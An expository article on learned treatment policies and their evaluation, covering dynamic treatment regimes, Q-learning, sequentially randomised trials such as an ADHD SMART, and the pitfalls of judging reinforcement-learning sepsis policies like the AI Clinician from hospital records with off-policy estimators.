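# Deploying learned treatment policies only where they beat the standard of care

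## Treatment policies, patient states and the standard of care

A treatment policy is a rule that maps what clinicians know about a patient at a given moment to a treatment. Medicine already has many. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* gives the simple example of the rabies guideline, under which someone who has only touched or fed the animal gets no treatment and riskier contact calls for more. Committees write such guidelines from trials and experience. A learned treatment policy comes from fitting the rule to data on past patients with a statistical method or machine-learning program, and it can use dozens of measurements, whereas the rabies rule needs one or two. Researchers have fitted such policies for conditions including sepsis, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and cancer. They hope the policies will give patients better results than ordinary care, but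 a policy that does so on average can still harm some patients.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy raises survival by 3 percentage points over ordinary care in 60% of patients, changes nothing in 30%, and lowers survival by 12 points in the remaining 10%. The average gain over all patients is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.6 points. A hospital that used the policy only in the first group, and ordinary care for everyone else, would gain 1.8 points. For every 10,000 patients, that means 180 extra survivors instead of 60. The difference of 120 consists of people in the smallest group who would have lived under ordinary care. Nobody could see these differences between groups from the average. A large enough trial in all patients would find a real benefit of 0.6 points, and a hospital might well adopt the policy for everyone on that evidence.

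The figure of 1.8 assumes that the hospital can tell the three groups apart perfectly, which no hospital can do. But imperfect sorting can still be worthwhile. If the hospital identifies only half of the patients who benefit and treats everyone else as before, it gains 0.9 points, which is more than it would gain from using the policy everywhere. It would need to identify a third of them to match using the policy everywhere. Applying the policy to a patient it harms is a worse mistake than missing one who benefits, because each harmed patient cancels the gain from four who benefit. A restricted policy follows the learned policy where somebody has shown a benefit and ordinary care elsewhere.

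### States, values and regimes

A policy chooses a treatment based on the patient state, a summary of the patient's measurements and history. The amount of information in this summary varies widely. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* uses a warfarin study as its illustration. In that study, the state at each visit is a measurement of how readily the blood clots, the decision is a dose of the drug, and the outcome is the total time during follow-up that the patient's clotting stays within a target range. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) use a state of 46 variables for every four-hour block for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

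The value of a policy is the expected outcome if everyone followed it. If ordinary care in the three-group example saves 80% of patients, its value is 0.80, the learned policy's value is 0.806, and the value of the policy restricted to the first group is 0.818. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines value using potential outcomes. Y\*(d) is the outcome a patient would have had under policy d, whatever treatment the patient actually received. The value of d is the average of Y\*(d) over the population, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest value. We observe only one potential outcome for each patient, so a method has to estimate the average from other patients' records.

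Warfarin patients make repeated visits, and the right dose at the third visit depends on what happened after the second. Statisticians call a policy for such a sequence of decisions a dynamic treatment regime. Most later work uses the definition from Susan Murphy's *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2003), which describes a regime as "a list of decision rules, one per time interval". Each rule adjusts the treatment to the patient's changing condition. *Statistical Inference in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2010) lists treatment policies, adaptive interventions and adaptive treatment strategies as synonyms.

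The theory predates the definition and goes back to the physician James Robins. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, date his interest to 1982 and name two sources. One was the healthy worker survivor effect, a problem in occupational health. People who fall ill tend to leave a job, so those with the longest exposure to its hazards can look deceptively well. The other source was his experience of trying to adjust a patient's treatments as laboratory results came in.

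The standard regression of the time went wrong when past exposure affected a variable that in turn affected both later exposure and the outcome. For example, smoking causes emphysema, which affects both whether a person keeps smoking and how long that person lives. Analysts who leave emphysema out mix up the effect of later smoking with the effect of the disease, while those who adjust for it in the usual way remove part of the harm done by earlier smoking. Robins proved that the regression could find an effect of the exposure where there was none, whether or not the analyst adjusted for such a variable.

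His remedy, published in 1986, was the g-formula. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain it with HIV patients who may get antiretroviral drugs at two times, with a CD4 count (a measure of the immune system) taken just before the second. To find what proportion would survive if all of them had the drugs both times, the analyst takes the patients who had the drugs the first time and splits them into those with high and low CD4 counts. The analyst finds the survival rate in each group among patients who had the drugs again, then weights the two rates by each group's share of everyone treated the first time. In an invented example, if 70% had a high count, and survival after a second treatment was 90% with a high count and 60% with a low one, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Because the weights include patients whom doctors did not treat again, the result does not depend on how doctors chose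 whom to treat a second time.

Murphy and Robins each later developed methods for finding the best regime, using closely related models. *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* showed that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's and that Murphy's estimates are less precise than they could be.

### Which standard of care?

"Ordinary care" in the three-group example is what doctors call the standard of care, the treatment patients would receive without the learned policy. People use "standard of care" to mean different things, and a policy can beat it in one sense and do worse than it in another.

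In research that learns policies from hospital records, "standard of care" usually means what the clinicians in those records did. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) equate it with the "behavior policy", the pattern of choices in the historical data. They add that this policy need not be optimal or even follow safety guidelines, because patients have their own preferences, clinics run short of time, and doctors differ in experience. Their method applies guidelines separately, as constraints on what the learned policy may recommend.

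When a professional body speaks of the standard of care, it is more likely to mean the guideline itself, and in a randomised trial the phrase refers to whatever the control arm receives. Treatment for attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children shows how much these can differ. *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) reports that medication is the most common treatment in practice and often the only one, even for young children, for whom professional guidelines recommend behavioural treatment first. The guidelines also differ from one another. *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*, a paper from the European ADHD Guidelines Group, compares several. For a school-age child, one goes from information and support straight to medication if the impairment persists, while another keeps psychological treatment for all mild and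 moderate cases.

The best-known ADHD trial, the Multimodal Treatment Study, used yet another kind of control arm. It randomised 579 children to four groups, which *Treatment of Children With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) and Irritability* describes as carefully managed medication, intensive behavioural treatment, both together, and a comparison group of 146 children who went to community treatment of their parents' choosing. *State of the Evidence for Use of Psychotropic Medications in School-Age Youth* reports that after 14 months, medication alone and the combination had both done better than either behavioural treatment or community care. But the medication arm began with a month of double-blind testing to find each child's best dose, so a family doctor who prescribes the same drug without that month is not giving the treatment that did better in the trial.

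A claim that a learned policy beats the standard of care is incomplete unless the standard is specified. Suppose that, for the same kind of patient, survival is 0.80 under the learned policy, 0.77 under the clinicians in the records, who often started treatment late, and 0.81 under strict adherence to the guideline. Suppose also that survival is 0.80 in the control arm of a later trial, where research staff keep reminding clinicians of the guideline. The policy beats recorded practice by three percentage points, matches the control arm and does worse than the guideline. Its developers could truthfully announce that it improves on the standard of care, but a hospital would do better to enforce the guideline it already has. Much of what the policy learned from the data may simply be the guideline, which the more careful clinicians in the records were following.

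### What the data have to be like

Learning a policy from data means using what happened to patients to infer what would have happened to them under other treatments. Wang and Tom set out the assumptions this inference requires, and three of them matter most here.

Consistency is the assumption that a patient's recorded outcome is the outcome which the recorded treatment brings about. It sounds empty until one looks at how an analyst codes a treatment. In the sepsis data of Luo and colleagues, each patient gets intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The dose of each falls into one of five classes for every four-hour block, which makes 25 possible treatments. Two patients in the same class may have had a steady infusion and a late rush, or doses from opposite ends of the class. If those lead to different outcomes, then the class has no single effect, and a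 nurse who reads a recommendation for it cannot tell which version to give. (Wang and Tom add a separate condition, that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. It is plausible for sepsis and fails for vaccines.)

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is harder to meet. It requires that, among patients with the same recorded history, no other factor influenced both the treatment they got and the outcome. Doctors give more treatment to sicker people, and the analyst can allow for this where they follow a written rule. But staff also use their own judgement, which draws on things that nobody writes down. In *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001) call selection by rule planned and selection by judgement unplanned.

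Differences between patients that the records miss can badly mislead a learned policy. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but half look worse at the bedside in a way the database doesn't capture. Of those who look worse, 60% survive, compared with 90% of the others. A drug has no effect, but clinicians reasonably give it to 80 of the 100 who look worse and 20 of the 100 who do not. Among the 100 treated patients, 0.6 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 66 survive. Among the 100 untreated patients, 0.6 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 84 survive. The drug therefore appears to lower survival by 18 percentage points, and a policy fitted to these records would learn to withhold it. The policy would also learn to withhold a drug that actually saved 10 in every 100 patients. Collecting two million such records instead of 200 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

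Recording what clinicians saw would help. Robins saw the epidemiologist's job as using knowledge of the subject to measure enough about each patient that the study resembles a trial with randomly assigned treatments. Richardson and Rotnitzky remark that one can never be certain the epidemiologist has succeeded.

The last assumption is support, also called positivity, which requires that every treatment the policy might choose had some chance of being given to patients with the same history. Some treatments are missing from the records for good reason. Patients with a severe penicillin allergy do not get penicillin, so the records hold no information about what it would do to them, and a sensible policy leaves the option out. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012) likewise leaves out options that are unethical or impossible after certain histories.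 Treatments that are allowed but rare are harder to handle. If 3 of 2,000 patients in some state had a high dose and all 3 lived, the formal condition holds and the estimated survival is 100%, but 3 patients are far too few to make that estimate reliable. A statistical model can fill such gaps by extending a trend from patients who did get the treatment. Wang and Tom note that this relaxes the requirement, but the estimate then depends on the model being right where there are few or no patients to check it against.

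An analyst can check support by counting patients, but can't detect an unmeasured confounder that way. Policies learned from records therefore remain open to doubt, however many patients the records cover.

### Learning the last decision first

Suppose the data meet these conditions and treatment takes two steps. The standard method for learning the regime is Q-learning, where Q stands for the quality of a treatment in a given state. It starts from the last decision and works backwards.

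In another example with invented numbers, a disease has two possible first drugs, A and B. 40% of patients respond to A and 50% respond to B. Responders to either drug stay on it, and 80% of them go into remission. Non-responders can either take a higher dose or add another drug. Among non-responders to A, 35% go into remission with the higher dose and 60% with the added drug. Among non-responders to B, 40% do with the higher dose and 30% with the added drug.

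The method settles the second step first. For non-responders to A the best choice is the addition, worth 0.6, and for non-responders to B it is the higher dose, worth 0.4. Only then does it turn to the first step, and it judges each drug on the understanding that the best second step will follow:

A: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

B: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

Drug A is the better first treatment, although fewer patients respond to it. A doctor who compared the two drugs by response rate would choose B. A researcher who compared final outcomes might also choose B, if the doctors in the data always raised the dose when a drug failed. A would then have led to remission in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.53 of patients, against 0.60 for B. How well a first treatment works depends on what follows it, and the records contain the treatments that doctors chose next, which may not have been the best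 ones.

Let Q₂(history, a₂) be the expected final outcome for a patient with that history who gets second treatment a₂, and let V₂ be the largest value of Q₂ over the available treatments. Then Q₁(state, a₁) is the expected value of V₂ after first treatment a₁, and the best first treatment maximizes Q₁. This two-step calculation is the g-formula with the best second treatment in place of a fixed one. With more steps, the same calculation repeats, moving one decision earlier each time.

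Real patients can be in too many states to list in a table of percentages, so the analyst fits a regression for each decision. Wang and Tom work through a simulated example with 500 people, one measurement before each of two decisions, and an outcome for which higher is better. The first regression predicts the outcome from the history and the second treatment. The resulting rule is to treat at the second decision if the measurement is below 312. They then replace each person's actual outcome with the one predicted under the best second treatment and fit another regression to those predictions. This gives the rule to treat at the first decision if the measurement is below 204. The average outcome in the data was 999, and the fitted model predicts an average of 1,114 under the learned regime, which nobody in the simulation had followed.

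The prediction can be wrong in ways that more data would not fix. Taking the better of two treatments puts a kink in the earlier step's curve where the better treatment changes, and a straight-line regression cannot fit it. Wang and Tom note that if any of the regressions has the wrong form, the method may choose the wrong regime however large the sample. The method also takes the largest of several noisy estimates, which is often one that chance has pushed upwards, and the estimates are noisiest for treatments that few patients received. The problem gets worse in offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy for a long sequence of decisions from existing records, often using the same backward logic with neural networks in place of regressions. Nambiar and colleagues warn that common methods can overestimate the quality of treatments absent from the data and so select unacceptable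 or even unsafe ones.

### Trials that randomise more than once

Randomisation removes the need for the two most troublesome assumptions. If a coin decides who gets which treatment, the doctor's unrecorded impressions have no influence on the choice, and every option has a known chance of being used. An ordinary trial randomises each participant once, which is enough for a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, statisticians have proposed the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART. Researchers randomise each participant at every decision point, and the options and their probabilities may depend on how the participant has done so far. Robins had already analysed a design of this type in the 1980s as the ideal that a good observational study imitates. *A case study of SMART attributes* (Moodie, Karran and Shortreed, 2016) gives the basic reason for the design, which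 is that finding the best sequence of treatments requires studying the sequences themselves. Separate trials of drug A, drug B and each of the second steps might miss the result in the example above, because the effect of a second step may depend on which drug failed before it.

Pelham and colleagues, including Murphy, completed a trial in children with ADHD. It enrolled 152 children aged 5 to 12 in three yearly cohorts, and 146 of them finished the study. At the start of the school year, the researchers randomised each child to a low dose of either medication or behavioural treatment. The medication was methylphenidate, for most children 10 mg of an extended-release form on school days. The behavioural treatment was eight group training sessions for the parents and brief advice to the teacher on setting up a daily report card, which earned the child rewards at home. After eight weeks, and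 every month after that, the team assessed whether the child was still impaired. Children who were doing well continued as before. The researchers randomised the others again, either to more of the same treatment or to the addition of the other one. The main outcome was how often the child broke classroom rules, which independent observers counted at the end of the year.

Starting with medication looked better on early results but worse by the end of the year. At school, 47% of the children who began with medication needed further treatment during the year, compared with 67% of those who began with behavioural treatment. But by the end of the year, the children who had started with behavioural treatment broke 8.4 rules an hour, compared with 12.6 for those who had started with medication (p < 0.01). Drug A in the invented example shows the same reversal.

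The design also contains four complete regimes, one for each combination of first treatment and back-up. A child who responded to the first treatment fits two of them, because that child never needed the back-up, while a child who was randomised a second time fits only one. A simple average would therefore give responders too much weight. To correct for this, the researchers give responders a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 4, the inverse of their chances (one half and one quarter) of following any particular regime. *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes*, the report of a later SMART, uses the same weights.

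| Start with | If that is not enough | Rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events per school year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural treatment | More behavioural treatment | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioural treatment | Add medication | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication | Add behavioural treatment | 14.3 | 5.5 |
| Medication | More medication | 12.7 | 1.9 |

Pelham and colleagues judge behavioural treatment with medication as the back-up to be the best regime, because it did best on most of their measures. But on the main outcome, behavioural treatment throughout had the lower figure (p = 0.054). Which regime has the highest value therefore depends on which outcome is counted, and randomisation cannot settle that choice. The starting treatment made practically no difference to some outcomes, such as teachers' and parents' ratings of ADHD symptoms at the end of the year.

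Medication followed by behavioural treatment did badly, even though it contains the same two treatments as the regime that Pelham and colleagues prefer. They attribute this to how often parents attended training sessions. Of the families who began with behavioural treatment, 69% attended an adequate number of sessions, compared with 11% of those who were offered the training only after medication had fallen short. In the second group, 60% attended none. The order of treatments changed how much of the second one people took up, which trials of each treatment on its own could not have shown.

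The trial was small for the questions it was meant to answer. Only 35 families were in the group that started with medication and had behavioural treatment added, and several of the differences between back-up treatments are no more than trends. The analysis also left out the six families who withdrew. Among children who needed a back-up, those who got more behavioural treatment after a behavioural start ended at 6.6 violations an hour, and those who got more medication after a medication start ended at 14.5. This difference does not show that one back-up is better than the other, because chance did not decide which children needed one. A smaller share of children needed a back-up after starting with medication, and they may well have been the harder cases. The comparison of 8.4 with 12.6 is the trial's most secure finding. It avoids this problem because it includes almost everyone in the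 two groups formed by the first randomisation. *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* reports that starting with behavioural treatment also cost less over the school year.

Some SMARTs detect no difference between treatment sequences. *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* reports on 850 patients who began therapy by written messages or by video. The researchers re-randomised the 501 who had not responded by week 5. Among patients who completed the week 12 questionnaire, the response rates were 47.5% for those who started with messages and 47.2% for those who started with video. The second randomisation made no detectable difference either. For these patients, a policy that chose between messages and video would have improved outcomes little on average.

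SMARTs are still rare but are becoming more common. Egesa, Bonnett and colleagues (2025), in *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards*, searched five databases up to June 2024 and found 80, twice as many as a review of the literature to 2019. Only 35 were completed trials, published over about three decades, and the other 45 were protocols. Nearly three quarters came from the United States. Psychiatric disorders accounted for 27 and substance use for 15. More have followed, including *Interventions for methamphetamine use among people on methadone maintenance treatment in Vietnam*, a trial in 15 clinics.

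Most of these trials do not use the design for its distinctive purpose. Of the 35 completed trials, 33 primarily aimed to estimate the effect of a treatment at a single step, and 3 to compare whole regimes. Q-learning appears in 14 of the 80 trials, always as a secondary or exploratory analysis. The median completed trial had 360 participants, which is enough to compare a few regimes that branch on whether the patient has responded, but far too few to learn what to do in hundreds of different patient states. Policies that fine-grained have had to be learned from hospital records, with the assumptions that requires. Sepsis is not among the conditions Egesa and colleagues list, and the best-known learned policy for it, the AI Clinician, was built from the records of intensive-care patients.

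## Judging a sepsis policy from old records

Intensive-care doctors treat septic patients with fluid and vasopressors, but they disagree about how much of each to give, despite decades of research and international guidelines. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, describe wide variation in practice and no clear optimal solution. This variation helps anyone learning a policy from records, because similar patients have received different doses. Sepsis also involves repeated decisions, heavy monitoring and an unambiguous outcome. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports that it is the most costly condition in US hospitals. The data were also easy to get, because MIMIC-III, an open-access database, holds more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions from 2001 to 2012.

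Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, trained on 17,083 MIMIC-III patients, in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted each block by its measurements into one of 750 clusters, which served as the patient's state. The treatment was one of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose described earlier. They built a model of the disease by estimating from the records how often patients in each state, on each combination, moved to each other state, died or went home. Patients scored +100 if they survived 90 days and −100 if they died, with no points for anything in between. The learned policy was the one with the highest expected score in the model, excluding treatments that clinicians had rarely given. On average it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the clinicians had given, and its estimated value was higher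 than theirs.

The policy's developers call it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). To check the model, they simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' own policy, and 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data. This close match tests the model only on the mix of treatments that clinicians actually chose, while the policy's supposed advantage comes from choosing differently.

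By March 2019, other researchers had already used the team's sepsis dataset in well over a dozen preprints. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) turned the task into a standard test environment for learning algorithms, with a warning against drawing conclusions from it for medical practice. None of these researchers could try a policy on a patient, so they all relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data produced under another.

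### Why agreement with the model proves little

The simplest evaluation compares patients whose treatment happened to match the policy with those whose treatment did not. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, for example, a learned policy adjusts breathing support as patients wake from general anaesthesia. Outcomes were worse the further the clinicians' settings were from the policy's. A harmful policy can produce the same pattern, so this result does not establish that following the policy would help.

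Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 patients are stable and 200 are unstable. Stable patients survive 95% of the time whatever the dose. Unstable patients survive 60% of the time on the clinicians' usual dose and 50% of the time on the dose the policy recommends. Clinicians give the policy's dose to 90% of stable patients and 10% of unstable ones. So 720 stable and 20 unstable patients get the policy's dose, and 684 + 10 = 694 of these 740 survive, or 94%. Of the other 260, 76 + 108 = 184 survive, or 71%.

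Patients whose doses matched the policy's had a survival rate 23 percentage points higher than the others. But if every patient had received the policy's dose, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% would have survived, compared with the 87.8% who did. Adopting the policy would cause 18 more deaths per thousand patients. The 23-point difference is misleading because most of the patients whose doses matched would have survived anyway.

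### Reweighting the patients who match

Importance sampling corrects the mix. It weights each matching patient by one divided by the chance that clinicians would choose the policy's dose for someone in that state. A matching stable patient counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 patients, and a matching unstable patient counts as 10. The 720 matching stable patients then represent all 800 stable patients, and the 20 matching unstable patients represent all 200 unstable ones. The estimate is 86%, which is correct.

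This estimate is correct only because the patient state includes whether someone was stable. If the records left that out, clinicians would appear to agree with the policy 74% of the time for every patient, stable or not. All matching patients would then get the same weight, and the estimate would go back to 94%. This is the unmeasured confounding described in the previous section, and no choice of weights removes it.

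For a sequence of decisions the weights multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the standard formula. For a patient with recorded states s₁ to s_T and treatments a₁ to a_T, the weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π is the probability that the learned policy would choose the recorded treatment, and b is the probability that clinicians would. The policy's estimated value is the average of weight times outcome over all patients. If the policy picks one treatment with certainty at each step, π is either 1 or 0, so a single disagreement with the recorded treatment gives the patient a weight of zero.

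Suppose each patient in the example now needs two decisions. Survival rates are the same as before for patients whose treatment matches the policy both times, and overall survival is still 87.8%. About 648 of the stable patients match at both decisions. For unstable patients, clinicians agree with the policy one time in ten at each decision, so only 2 of the 200 match both times, and each carries a weight of 100. The policy's estimated survival rate is 76% if both die, 86% if one lives, and 96% if both live. Each has an even chance of living, so there is a one-in-four chance that this harmful policy will seem to save 8 more patients in every 100 than the clinicians did.

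The estimate can even exceed 100%. If there happened to be three matching unstable patients instead of two and all three lived, the formula would give a survival rate of 106%. Weighted importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's result, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which would give 1,060/1,100, or 96%. That figure is possible but still far too high, and it depends on the same three people. The weighted version is somewhat biased, but its estimates vary less.

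Analysts measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give about as precise an estimate. The usual formula squares the sum of the weights and divides by the sum of their squares. In the two-decision example with two unstable matches, the result is 48, so the 1,000 records, 650 of which match, provide about as much information as 48 patients would. Even 48 overstates the evidence on unstable patients, for whom the choice of dose matters, because only two of the matching records are theirs.

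Sepsis policies are hard to judge from old records because few patients' histories match a policy from start to finish. Gottesman and colleagues worked with 19,275 patients, whose stays averaged 13 four-hour blocks. If clinicians agreed with a policy half the time at each block, independently, one history in 8,192 would match throughout, or about two patients in the whole dataset. Komorowski and colleagues defend the AI Clinician's support in the data by pointing out that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This keeps the policy away from treatments that nobody used. But at 5% a step, the chance of four matching decisions in a row is one in 160,000, and in the other 237 states, clinicians chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

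### Filling the gaps with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need complete matches. The analyst fits regressions backward from the last decision, as in Q-learning, but at each decision carries back the prediction for the treatment the policy would choose instead of the largest prediction. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction at the first decision. The 0.53 in the previous section, for drug A followed by a higher dose, comes from the same calculation without the regressions.

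Every patient contributes to this at every step, whether or not the rest of the stay matches the policy. In the two-decision example, the model of the second decision can be fitted to all the unstable patients who got the policy's dose at that point, which is about 20 people instead of 2. However, the estimate relies on the model, especially in states where few patients had the recommended treatment.

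Some researchers skip the separate evaluation and report the values that the learning algorithm assigned to its own policy. These values tend to be too high because they are the maxima of noisy estimates. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that, across about 450 training runs on stroke records, the algorithm's own values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.89), while the algorithms' own values ranked them poorly (below 0.3).

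A doubly robust estimate uses weighted patient outcomes to correct a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts that under the policy 95% of stable patients and 70% of unstable ones would survive, or 90% overall. The 70% figure is too high. Of the two unstable patients whose recorded treatment matched the policy, one lived and one died, so the model overpredicted by 0.4 survivors. Each of the two has a weight of 100 in a dataset of 1,000 patients, so the correction is 0.4 × 100 / 1,000, or 4 percentage points, which brings the estimate down to the true 86%. The method is called doubly robust because, in simple settings, it gives the right answer in large samples if either the model or the weights are right. It can still be far off when few patients match. If both unstable patients had lived, the corrected estimate would have been 96%. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*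 (2021) makes the general point that the doubly robust estimator also depends on the effective sample size, because it uses the same weights as simple weighting does.

### What the critics found

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, tried these methods on sepsis some months before the AI Clinician appeared in print. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients, which no clinician would do. In the data, these patients nearly always get aggressive treatment and often die, so the algorithm associates aggressive treatment with death. It has almost no record of what happens to them without treatment, so it can rate minimal treatment as the better option.

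The policies were also unstable. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 clusters and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A hospital that adopted one of these policies would be giving most patients doses that depended on the random starting point.

They then compared estimators, using 750 clusters and 50 random splits of the data into training and test sets. On their scale, which also used +100 and −100 but gave later outcomes less weight, the clinicians' policy was worth about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. Using a model learned from the training data, they estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care unusually fast. Estimates from importance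 sampling without the weighted correction varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the scale itself. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the clinicians' policy, but it relied on the same optimistic model. When the researchers used a weighted estimator without the model, they could no longer distinguish the apparent advantage from noise.

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in early 2019, and the 2019 paper by Komorowski and colleagues is largely a reply to it. Jeter's group had found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling. Komorowski's group replied that evaluating such a policy discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest. This explanation is plausible, but it does little to defend the method, because weighting is meant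 to correct for that difference. If weighting fails here, either the 750 states mix patients of different severity or too few sick patients went untreated for the weights to work. Both faults could affect the score of any other policy.

Komorowski and colleagues argue that this bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's score, because a policy shaped by it would mostly recommend no drugs, and theirs recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. This rules out the crudest form of the problem, but within a state the policy may still favour whichever dose the milder cases happened to get. Their objection that Jeter's group did not reproduce their work is stronger. Jeter's group used its own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so the data could not show when to start either one.

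The no-drug policy became a standard check. Luo and colleagues included it in their study of sepsis policies, alongside policies that always gave the maximum dose, alternated between doses or chose at random. They ran 17,550 evaluations, varying the estimator, the group of patients and the definition of the reward. One reward counted only the final outcome, while the other two also counted intermediate improvements in clinical risk scores. The ranking of the algorithms changed with these choices, and under some of them random treatment scored higher than reinforcement learning. Because nobody believes that random doses are good for septic patients, such a result is a reason to doubt the combination of estimator and reward that produced it. Readers cannot detect this problem in a paper that reports one estimator, one reward and no naive policy.

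These records may also be less informative than their size suggests. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tried to predict how the severity of a patient's sepsis would change, with and without information about the clinicians' treatment. Including the treatment did not significantly improve the predictions. This result is preliminary and does not mean that the drugs have no effect. But if the records barely show that doses make a difference, they are a poor basis for choosing among 25 doses.

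### What happens inside four hours

The AI Clinician's four-hour blocks became a convention. Its developers concede that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data. Grouping events into blocks loses detail and can also reverse their order.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00 and a nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:10. Both events go into the same four-hour block, from 8:00 to 12:00. If the analyst uses the average pressure in that block as the patient's state when the dose was chosen, it includes readings taken after the drug had raised the pressure, which nobody could have known at 9:10. Analysts usually fix this by pairing each dose with measurements from the previous block. But then the nurse appears to have started the drug when the patient's pressure was normal, and the drug appears to have caused the fall at 9:00.

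Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this second error occurs. They searched the records of intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for glucose readings followed by a change in insulin rate within the same block. Grouping the data reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

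Frost and colleagues then ran a trial in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. An already trained program stood in for a competent clinician and treated 30 virtual patients at irregular intervals. They used the resulting records to train two reinforcement learning algorithms and a third that only imitates recorded decisions. The records were either left as they were or converted to regular intervals of 10 minutes, 2 hours or 4 hours, and the learned policies then treated virtual patients. With the original records, both reinforcement learning algorithms did better than the stand-in clinician. With the four-hour records, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician and up to 60% worse than they had with the original records. Since the imitation algorithm was also affected, the harm does not come solely from optimizing for high rewards.

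Fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped data did not reveal the failure. It predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, and no improvement in the estimator would have revealed that the blocks were at fault. It is uncertain how far this applies to sepsis. The virtual clinician acted at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulated patients also had fewer measurements than real ones, which may have made the loss of detail more harmful. Still, 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had converted their data to regular intervals.

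Shorter time steps may help. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall and were the most stable. This ranking also relies on off-policy evaluation, because nobody has treated patients with those policies. And shorter steps mean more decisions per patient, so a policy is less likely to match the clinicians' choices at every step.

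### Other hospitals and other departments

A policy's value depends on the patients and on how their data are recorded. Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy on a second database, eRI, drawn from many American hospitals. They found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. Many hospitals did not record the rate of infusion pumps in real time, and the team excluded any hospital whose data they doubted. They also kept only patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission to intensive care. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that the second test covers the hospitals with the best records. Hospitals that record doses badly could not use the policy, because they could not work out what it would recommend.

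Moving a policy to another department is a bigger step. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied the AI Clinician to data from the emergency department, where doctors make pivotal decisions about sepsis before the patient reaches intensive care, and asked whether those data are adequate for such a model. The data may be inadequate because a patient who arrived 20 minutes ago has few laboratory results, so the software must guess most of the patient's state. The policy also learned from people ill enough to be admitted to intensive care, and many emergency patients with the same early readings never are.

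Clinical practice also changes over time. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that such changes can make a model less accurate in new settings, and that estimates of its value may not hold there either. The AI Clinician's training data end in 2012, so even a perfect estimate of its advantage over the clinicians in those records would not show whether it beats clinicians working now.

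### A gain that disappeared in stroke records

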